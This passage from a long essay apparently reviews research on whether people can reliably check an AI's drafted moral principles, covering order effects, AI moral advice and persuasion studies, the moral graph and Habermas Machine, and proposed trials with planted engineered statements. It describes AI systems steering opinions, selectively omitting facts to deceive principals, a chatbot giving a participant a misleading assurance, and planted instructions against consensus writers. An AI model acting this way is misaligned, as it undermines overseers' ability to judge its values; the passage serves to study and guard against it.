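The other safeguard is to divide the principals into groups that do not communicate, and to give each group the cases in a different random order. The groups record their conclusions before comparing them. Because the order is random, the AI cannot use it to favor a principle. If the groups disagree, they have reason to suspect that the order influenced them, and can then discuss the cases together.

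A small number of principals usually could not tell an order effect from chance. By the usual statistical standard, they would need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 46 versus 70 percent. They would need nearly 150 in each to detect the difference between 46 and 62 percent found in the 2012 study. Ten cases can also be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders, so the groups could try only a tiny fraction of them.

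Randomizing the order of cases keeps order effects from all pushing judgments in the same direction. It does not make any individual's judgment more stable, and there is no special reason to think the average over many orders is correct. If groups that saw the cases in different orders agree, their conclusion does not depend much on the order, but they could still share the same prejudice.

The AI also remains free to choose the cases, and reordering them can't restore one it has left out. Since a single counterexample lowered agreement with a principle for hours, choosing the cases may give an AI more influence than ordering them. The principals should therefore write some of the cases themselves, or get them from people who disagree with the draft.

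Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that wording affected philosophers' answers about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. Participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The gamble was chosen by 79 percent of philosophers when the options said how many people would "die", but by 32 percent when equivalent options said how many would "be saved". The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the difference partly reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because people's second answers shifted toward their first even though the wording had not changed, and because experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

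*Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants on dilemmas like these, and shows that which of two acts people judge morally worse can depend on how researchers ask for the judgment. Randomizing the order of cases would not reveal this effect if every group answered in the same format, so the groups should also use different formats and wordings.

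### Whether people can correct for the effect

People who know about order effects might be able to allow for them. Principals could read about these experiments before they begin, then ask at each step whether they would have answered differently if the cases had come in another order. This takes almost no effort, so they should try it.

The evidence on whether it would work is not encouraging. In the 2015 study, 62 percent of the philosophers said they knew about framing effects, in which wording changes people's choices, but they were no less subject to them than the others. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half the participants to consider other ways of describing each case, which is close to the proposed remedy.

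Still, neither study included an explicit warning that order was likely to affect people's next answer. A reader of Schwitzgebel's blog suggested trying this, and he replied that he did not know how it would turn out. He thought a warning might reduce the effect, but it might also make people more anxious to be consistent, and he thinks that anxiety is part of what causes the effect. He added that people's answers could become stable without becoming correct.

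Principals would also struggle to know how large a correction to make. The rating of the switch case moved by one point on average, but some people may have changed their rating by several points and others not at all. A person who has seen the cases in only one order cannot tell how much it affected her. If everyone subtracted a point, people the order had not affected would introduce an error into their ratings.

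Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that training with feedback might do more than reflection. People can get feedback on whether their moral judgments depend on the order of the cases without anyone knowing which judgments are right. A colleague could give the principals the same cases in two orders, several months apart, and show them where their answers had changed. They would at least learn which of their judgments were too unstable to count for or against a draft.

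## Experiments with AI moral advice and AI persuasion

Changing the order of cases can shift people's judgments without giving them any reasons. In the wide test, an AI would also talk with the principals and argue for its proposal. Since late 2022, researchers have been measuring how such conversations affect people's views.

### Contradictory advice from ChatGPT

In an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and some answers supported the sacrifice while others opposed it. They kept three of each.

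A week later, each participant in an online experiment read one of these answers along with either the switch case or the footbridge case. Some were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, others that it came from a moral advisor. In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than those who read an argument against it. Advice from the supposed moral advisor even reversed the majority verdict on the footbridge case. Knowing that a chatbot had written the advice made almost no difference to its influence.

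Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have given the same verdict without any advice. The advice was assigned at random, so if they were right about themselves, the verdicts they said they would have given unaided should not have depended on which advice they read. But these verdicts also leaned toward the advice, in most conditions about as strongly as the actual ones. Participants estimated that only 67 percent of other people would have given the same verdict without advice.

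Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analyzed only the 767 who could say afterwards who had advised them and which side the advice took. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed the least attentive readers, on whom the advice may have had less effect. Because the experiment had no group without advice, it shows how far apart contradictory advice pushed people but not how far anyone moved from their own view.

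### Later experiments with newer models

Other researchers have since found similar effects. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had much the same effect as an expert's, although it did not affect every kind of decision. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted human advisors more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that more than 30 percent of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after a language model argued against it. The study did not test counterarguments from a person, which might have had the same effect.

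It is a good sign when people change their minds because of the reasons they were given, but worrying if they simply deferred. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to distinguish the two using everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. In the first study, with 189 people, those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than those who read the altruistic advice. Participants rated a supposed philosopher as more reliable than the AI, but followed both equally.

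In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with a program called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice on the dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the program to be useless during the chat; for example, it suggested that one person with lazy teammates hold daily interpretive dance sessions. When the program later gave sensible advice, these people still changed their answers as much as the others did. In a third study, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, although absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

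Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept advice that seems good enough. This is a problem for the wide test, which relies on people revising their judgments because of the arguments. If the principals would have made the same revision after a bare recommendation, that revision is weak evidence about the arguments. But the studies used minor dilemmas, and participants did not have to defend their answers to colleagues. The average change of 18.5 points in the second study also includes movement away from the advice and ordinary wavering, which the study could not separate out because no group answered twice without advice.

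Newer models are not always more consistent. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from an internet forum. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts, but retelling the conflict from another point of view changed 24.3 percent. Principals could therefore put each question to the AI in several forms and ignore advice that depends on the wording.

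Consistent advice can also do harm, because it pushes everyone in the same direction, while advice that varies at random pushes people in different directions. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about the trolley cases 1,000 times each. GPT-4o answered yes to diverting the trolley 41.5 percent of the time and never answered yes to pushing the stranger. The other model, o1-mini, which OpenAI had designed to reason at greater length, answered yes to diverting the trolley 99.2 percent of the time and to pushing the stranger 40.1 percent of the time. If o1-mini is wrong about diverting the trolley, its consistency makes its advice more harmful than GPT-4o's.

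### Comparing an AI with a professional ethicist

People also rate AI moral advice highly. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

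The raters had no independent way to check which answers were correct either. When someone calls advice morally correct, she is reporting that it fits her own judgment or persuaded her. A correct answer that challenged a widespread prejudice would probably have scored badly. Because such ratings are themselves a form of approval, they can't show whether approval by the principals is reliable.

Landes and colleagues' first study shows how much ratings can depend on the conclusion. GPT-4o wrote the advice on both sides, but people rated the quality of the altruistic advice 79 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice 39. The altruistic advice may have been better, but we can't establish this from the ratings, because people who merely preferred that advice would have given the same ones.

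Writing style may also affect how people rate AI moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them. The Psychologist reports that people tended to find the AI's evaluations more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this to the AI's style and notes that the human answers came from undergraduates. Researchers can reduce the problem by matching styles. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* did this by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Participants then judged which advice was more useful, rather than which was right.

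### An AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, measured persuasion directly in 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

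The human experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

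| Persuaders | Shift in agreement beyond the control group, in points | Additional shift achieved by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with the various human persuaders. In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

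The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters. So principals who limited their AI this way would still be talking to something about as persuasive as a champion debater.

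These results are limited evidence about principals. The participants were paid volunteers talking with strangers by text, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared material. The AI was instructed to persuade, which an AI helping with moral reflection might not be. Most importantly, a view about a policy is usually less firm than a considered judgment about whether a hospital may sacrifice a patient. The AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

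### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The AI's success would be somewhat reassuring if true claims persuaded people better than false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the factual claims from the conversations and check them by searching the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent.

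Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People also hardly noticed when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

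Comparisons between groups cannot prove that the number of claims was the cause, because the groups differed in other ways. The results from the slowed AI make this explanation more likely, but slowing the AI also changed the pace and length of its messages. The software checked only facts. People cannot look up whether an argument for equal welfare is sound, so they are unlikely to be better at spotting bad moral arguments than at spotting false statistics.

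### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 rated the proposals once more. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

Changes in people's moral views after talking with an AI may last at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of GPT-4o utilitarian principles and another deontological ones, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their results. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two copies before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone once more.

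Every dilemma involved a harmful act. In ten of them the harm brought a large benefit, and in the other ten a smaller one, so that even a utilitarian would reject it. From the answers, researchers can calculate two scores:

utilitarian score U = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

deontological score D = share rejected when the benefit is large ÷ (1 − U)

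Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten harms with small benefits and six of the ten with large ones. Then U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. U measures how much the results sway her, and D measures how often she rejects harm when the results don't sway her.

Each copy raised the score that matched its principles. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this to mean that people had internalized the arguments. That seems premature, because the last test used the same 20 dilemmas and some people may have remembered their earlier verdicts.

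Their second study, with 274 Americans, suggests that the influence can spread. A comparison group judged the dilemmas alone, and then everyone rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological copy, by raising people's deontological scores, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11, although it had discussed none of them. The utilitarian copy had no such effect. The estimate rests partly on a correlation between people's scores and their policy views, which could have other causes. But if it is right, principals who searched a transcript for passages about the patient might miss how the AI had changed their view of the patient.

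The fading of persuasion helps little if the principals decide while its effect is still strong. They could wait several months without discussing the draft with the AI, then vote again before the successor goes into use. A second vote would remove some of the AI's influence, but people also forget good arguments, and the human persuaders' effects faded just as much. The principals would therefore need to reread the arguments on both sides before voting again.

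### Rational persuasion and manipulation

None of these experiments shows whether the AI persuaded people in a legitimate way. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of the research, defines persuasion as influencing someone through her thinking or decision-making, in a way she could in principle resist. Rational persuasion does this openly, with reason, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation does it covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes decisions. Deception is manipulation that works by giving her false beliefs. Jones and Bergen add that a rationally persuaded person understands why her belief changed and endorses the new one, while a manipulated person who reflects on her decision cannot make sense of her own motives.

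Jones and Bergen acknowledge that there may be no clear line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The AI that debunked only the principals' judgment about the patient used facts selectively. The principals could explain afterwards exactly why they had changed their minds, so its persuasion counts as rational under the test of self-understanding.

But they had also acquired a false belief, that this judgment was easier to debunk than the ones supporting equal welfare. On Jones and Bergen's definition, this counts as deception, even though the AI never said anything false. However, nobody can reach this verdict without knowing how well the other judgments would withstand the same debunking, and the AI had not mentioned those judgments.

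Every explanation leaves most things out, so even an AI that sincerely wanted to avoid manipulating anyone would have to choose what to omit. Such selection is not wrong in itself. A lawyer who argues only for her client manipulates nobody, because the court knows her role and hears the other side. Whether an AI's selection is acceptable depends on whether its principals know how it chose. They could ask whether they would still accept its conclusion after learning its rule for choosing what to mention. If the rule was "whatever is most likely to convince these readers," they probably should not. However, the AI may be unable to state its rule, particularly if it picked up the habit from training on human approval.

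### A shared stock of arguments

Principals might guard against selection by consulting other people, but the arguments those people have encountered may also have been selected. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) argues that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown, and that the main danger is that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments," the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral, political and social questions.

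This could happen even if AI systems were no more persuasive than people and never deceived anyone. If most people learned about AI welfare from three companies' models, an objection that none of the models raised could drop out of public discussion, even though no single conversation would look manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues add that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, which gives them influence even if everyone has equal access. They also point out that cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

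The wide test is especially vulnerable to this because it asks people to consider the rival arguments they can find. Ten outside reviewers who prepared with the same model may agree because they read the same arguments, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who worked separately. The principals would do better to recruit some reviewers who wrote down their views before such models were common, or who disagree with the companies that make them.

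### A comparison group without the AI

Most of this research measures how much people change their views on one question at a time. Principals who accept a draft revise a whole set of principles and judgments together, and none of these experiments asked anyone to do that. Lyu and colleagues come closest, but they scored people's tendencies across dilemmas without asking them to state their principles or reconcile those principles with their verdicts. Revising a whole set could be harder for an AI to influence, because people would resist changes that did not fit their other beliefs. It could also be easier, since each change a person accepts makes the next one fit better.

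The principals could measure the AI's influence on their own deliberation with a comparison group. They would assign people at random to two conditions. Everyone would read the same draft, record initial judgments, and deliberate for the same length of time. One condition would include discussions with the AI, while people in the other would use only books, human critics and each other. Then:

effect of the AI = change in the groups with the AI − change in the groups without it

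Suppose support for equal welfare rises from 20 to 60 percent with the AI and from 20 to 35 percent without it. The AI's effect is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points, and the other 15 would have come from the draft and ordinary discussion. People who deliberate together influence each other, so twelve people in two groups of six count as closer to two observations than twelve. A reliable estimate would require many separate groups.

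Such a gap would show that the AI changed the outcome, but not that it made the outcome worse. The AI may have raised a sound argument that the comparison groups missed. The principals could give those groups a written list of the arguments that had changed people's minds, along with replies from critics, and let them deliberate again. If the comparison groups then changed their views too, the arguments were probably persuasive on their own. If they did not, the AI's fluency, speed or selection of arguments may have influenced people more than the arguments themselves did.

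The gap is more informative if a correct proposal is one the principals would endorse after reflecting without being steered, because the comparison groups are closer to that condition. Their judgments still can't be treated as correct answers, since the groups may lack time or share a prejudice.

Finding no gap between the conditions would not rule out problems with the draft. If the AI had written it to match what people already believed, participants in both conditions would accept it without any discussion. The comparison groups may also have absorbed the same AI's arguments earlier, from daily use or from colleagues.

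Krügel and colleagues' design suggests another test, which measures error without requiring anyone to know whether the draft is correct. The principals could have an AI argue for the draft with some people and against it with others, chosen at random. Suppose 70 percent of those who hear the case for the draft accept it, and 30 percent of those who hear the case against it do. If the draft is correct, 70 percent of the second group wrongly rejected it. If it is incorrect, 70 percent of the first group wrongly accepted it. Whichever is true, the error rate among people who heard the wrong side is at least the difference between the two acceptance rates, here 40 points. A small difference would prove much less, because both groups could be making the same mistake.

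## Two systems that draft value statements for people to endorse

In most of those experiments, the AI advised people on a single dilemma or argued for a position that someone else had chosen. Two research systems from 2024 come closer to what principals would face, because each uses an AI to draft a statement of what people value and then asks them whether they accept it. One interviews people separately and links their values in a network, and the other writes a joint statement for a small group. Their designers wanted to learn what people value or agree on, not whether people can catch an AI that is misleading them.

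### An interview that produces a card

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) set out to collect values that could guide an AI model's behavior. They argue that single words like "honesty" and slogans like "pro-life" are too vague for this. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided she cares about them for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend will check that it is open, but only her wish for a place that suits an intimate conversation reflects a value.

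Five hundred Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices in their own life or people they admired. Finally, it drafted a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to pay attention to.

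One participant chose the abortion question and began by saying that the girl would be committing murder. The chatbot asked about a hard decision in which faith had guided her. She remembered thinking she was pregnant in college. She would have had an abortion then, because she was more concerned about herself, but her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. In response to further questions, she said that she now tries to consider other people's feelings and looks to the Bible for guidance.

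The chatbot drafted a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She approved of this only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still refused. It repeated this assurance and asked only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked her for submitting her value but did not add her condition to the card.

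The assurance was misleading, since Klingefjord and colleagues were collecting cards to shape how a model treats everyone. Whatever one thinks of her condition, she noticed that the draft did not say what she believed, and she objected three times. Her judgment worked as a check, but the AI that wrote the draft also decided what counted as approval. One transcript cannot show how often this happened. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because the chatbot drew out the concerns behind a slogan.

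### From cards to a moral graph

Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card. Before showing anyone a new card, the program looked for an earlier one with the same meaning and, if it found one, showed that instead. When Klingefjord and colleagues later asked about these merged cards, 95 percent of participants said theirs represented them well.

Participants then compared values. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another, in a given context, if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. To make this easier to judge, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another. In one story, the narrator exhausts himself by relying on discipline, then a conversation about astronomy convinces him that curiosity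 is a better source of motivation. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If a majority said yes, an arrow connected the two values and pointed to the wiser one.

The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm devised by Google's founders to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for beating a highly ranked value than for beating a low-ranked one. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D have each won one comparison, but with PageRank's usual settings D scores 47 percent, A 34 percent and B 18 percent. This lets good judgments build on one another, but an engineered card could also rise above a whole branch of the graph with one persuasive story about why it improves on the leading card.

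In the follow-up survey, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent said theirs had ended up in a fair position. An appendix takes this second figure to show that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That goes too far, because someone can accept the position as fair and still think their own value is wiser.

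In another step, participants picked which of six cards would be wise to apply to their question. They chose 38 percent of the cards they saw, so they were not approving everything. They also chose cards written for other questions as often as cards written for their own, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But the program had selected all six for their similarity to the participant's own value, so the result is weak evidence of whether people can tell a suitable card from an unsuitable one.

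One finding rests on more than endorsement. In 60 interviews, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common card among these participants was "Informed Autonomy". As more people's comparisons came in, this card rose to the top of the PageRank order for the abortion question, although the program had no instructions about whose experience to favor. It slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Relevant experience is a sensible stand-in for expertise, but the finding covers only one card on one question.

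### A statement written for a group

The second system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A typical round takes about 15 minutes:

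1. Around five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner of this simulated election.
4. The system repeats this to produce several winners. The participants rank them and write critiques of their favorite.
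5. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The research involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, one member of each of 75 groups acted as a mediator and could earn a bonus for writing the statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still agreed more with the machine's after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and this comparison left out the critiques.

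In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time, but they might have favored it only because they had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 245 people write critiques and then compare statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked that version's statements higher, which suggests that the critiques improved the statements.

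Participants' own views also changed. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the share of members who agreed with a position and the share who disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit didn't change.

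People may not have noticed all of this. In 60 percent of cases they said their view had not changed, yet in 67 percent they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than what they had written themselves. So in at least 27 percent of cases, someone reported no change and still preferred the machine's words to their own. The machine may have put their view better, or they may have adopted a slightly different view without realizing it, as people did in the choice blindness experiments.

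Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved toward a position because the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no statistically significant relationship. This is mildly reassuring, but they scored each statement only by where it fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the position. A statement can score exactly in the middle and still leave out the best argument on one side.

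### Criticism and follow-up work

Much of the later criticism concerns the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not hold that deliberation should be organized around reaching consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that choices about what to optimize, what to train on and how to combine opinions already imply a view of what deliberation is for.

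The machine also works from people's opinions as given, without checking facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it suits only participants who are already informed. Manipulation could come from participants as well as from the AI. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that ordinary language models writing consensus statements are widely vulnerable to participants who plant instructions in their submissions.

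Some of the machine's designers have since described problems with it in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements. They add that a statement based on 1,000 opinions is already hard to check, and that the AI might have invented some of those opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in stages that people can inspect. They would also show participants how the system expects them to vote, so that participants can correct its predictions. Both ideas would help honest principals catch honest errors, but the article doesn't test them.

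*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes more attention than most people can spare. That may be reasonable for routine questions, but it would defeat the purpose of checking an AI's values, since the judgments meant to test the AI would come from an AI. Simulated groups may also agree too readily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that the simulated groups reported more consensus than the human discussion they were replaying.

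### Which parts of reflective equilibrium they include

Both systems contain some of what the wide test needs, though neither set out to carry it out.

| Part of the method | Moral graph | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | One of three questions, plus choices from the participant's life | One policy question at a time, with no cases to test the statement on |
| Principles | Values cards, each tied to a context | The group statement |
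| Revision | Edits to the card, and judgments about which values are wiser | One round of critiques |
| Rival theories | Only other participants' cards | Only other drafts by the same system |
| Record of prior judgments | The interview, but no ratings from before it | Written opinions, and ratings before and after |
| Deliberately bad proposal | None reported | None reported |

A participant can ask for changes to a card or a statement, but neither system shows her where it conflicts with something else she believes and has her decide which to revise. The moral graph comes closest, because participants are asked whether giving up one value for another is a gain in wisdom, but the question comes with a story written to make the change look like progress.

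Both studies measured endorsement, but neither tested whether people would reject a plausible engineered statement, so how often such statements would pass remains unknown. The Habermas Machine's own statements fit the definition of an engineered proposal, because the system picks the candidate it predicts people will like best. That is a sensible way to look for common ground, but it means that participants' later approval mainly confirms that the prediction was good.

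### A trial with planted statements

Researchers could find out how well people reject engineered statements by planting some. They would need statements they know to be wrong, which they could get from participants' own firm judgments. The trial might go like this:

1. Participants judge a set of cases before they see any draft. The organizers pick a verdict that nearly all of them firmly reject, for instance that a hospital may deceive its patients to save money.
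2. An AI writes honest statements based on the participants' judgments. It also writes engineered ones, which imply the rejected verdict but sound as acceptable as possible. Editors match the two kinds for length and style, and confirm that each engineered statement really has the implication.
3. Each participant receives one statement at random, without knowing which kind it is, and accepts or rejects it. Some apply the narrow test, with only their own judgments to go by. Others also see rival statements and hear from outside critics, and some of these discuss the draft with the AI.
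4. Participants then learn what their statement implies about the hospital, and decide again.

The last step separates two kinds of false pass. People who accept an engineered statement but reject it after seeing its implication had overlooked that implication. People who still accept it have changed their minds about deceiving patients, and this should be most common among those who talked with the AI.

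Suppose 80 percent of participants accept the honest statements and 60 percent accept the engineered ones. A pass would then raise confidence that a statement is honest from 50 percent to only 57 percent (a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33). About 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a gap of that size. The organizers would also need many different planted statements, because a single one might happen to be clumsy. Even if reviewers rejected all of 60 independent planted statements, the true pass rate could be as high as 5 percent.

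The trial must include honest statements because people who expect engineered ones may become suspicious of everything. A group that rejected every engineered statement and nearly every honest one would have learned to reject statements without learning to tell the two kinds apart.

Researchers could run simpler versions on existing systems. For the moral graph, they could give half the participants a story in which someone moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story in which someone moves the other way. If 70 percent call the first change a gain in wisdom and 50 percent say the same of the second, the total is 120 percent. Two values cannot each be wiser than the other in the same context, so the stories must have swayed at least 20 percent of people. This would measure how far a convincing story can sway participants, which Klingefjord and colleagues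 acknowledge they don't know.

Researchers could build a second version of the Habermas Machine that picks, from the candidates with nearly equal predicted approval, the one that most favors a policy the group opposed beforehand. They could then count how often the critiques identify that policy. The critiques might help less than hoped, because the system can also learn from them what to fix. In the hospital case, the AI added its clause about patients in response to the principals' objection.

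As with planted debunking arguments, a good result would be weaker evidence about questions on which people have no firm view, because they could miss the errors in an engineered draft. A more capable AI than the one used in the trial could also write better plants. The measured pass rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Public judgments as independent evidence

So far, the principals have mostly been a small group checking a draft against their own judgments. The political theorist Alice Baderin has argued for including the public's judgments too. A philosopher who tests a principle on her own judgments may have unconsciously adjusted them to suit it. People who have never heard of the principle can't have done so, which makes their judgments independent evidence. Principals who have spent months discussing a draft, and can no longer remember how the cases first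 looked to them, may have adjusted their judgments in the same way as the philosopher.

The public's judgments can be independent and still wrong, and they can easily lose their independence if an AI collects them. The woman who wanted her card to apply only to Christians gave independent evidence in the interview, but that evidence was not preserved in the card.

Careful instructions may not prevent this. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. All nine shifted the opinions expressed, for example in favor of gun control and against atheism. A model's stated opinion only moderately predicted the direction of the shift, so principals could not rely on asking the model what it thinks.

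Tsirtsis and colleagues also show mathematically how small shifts add up when people influence one another through an AI. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and everyone starts at x. At each step, people give weight λ to their initial opinion and the rest to what they hear from others. The AI changes each opinion it passes on, keeping a share m of the original and replacing the rest with its own neutral point ν. In this simple case their model settles at:

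long-run opinion = (λx + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν) ÷ (1 − (1 − λ)m)

With x = 0.5, λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, a single edit moves an opinion from 0.50 to 0.53, which hardly anyone would notice. The group eventually settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large. These values are only an illustration, and two rounds with the Habermas Machine would be too few for the full effect to build up. But its participants never talk to each other directly, so they learn about each other's views only through the AI. Principals should therefore collect public judgments in people's own words and keep the originals.

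### One draft for people who disagree

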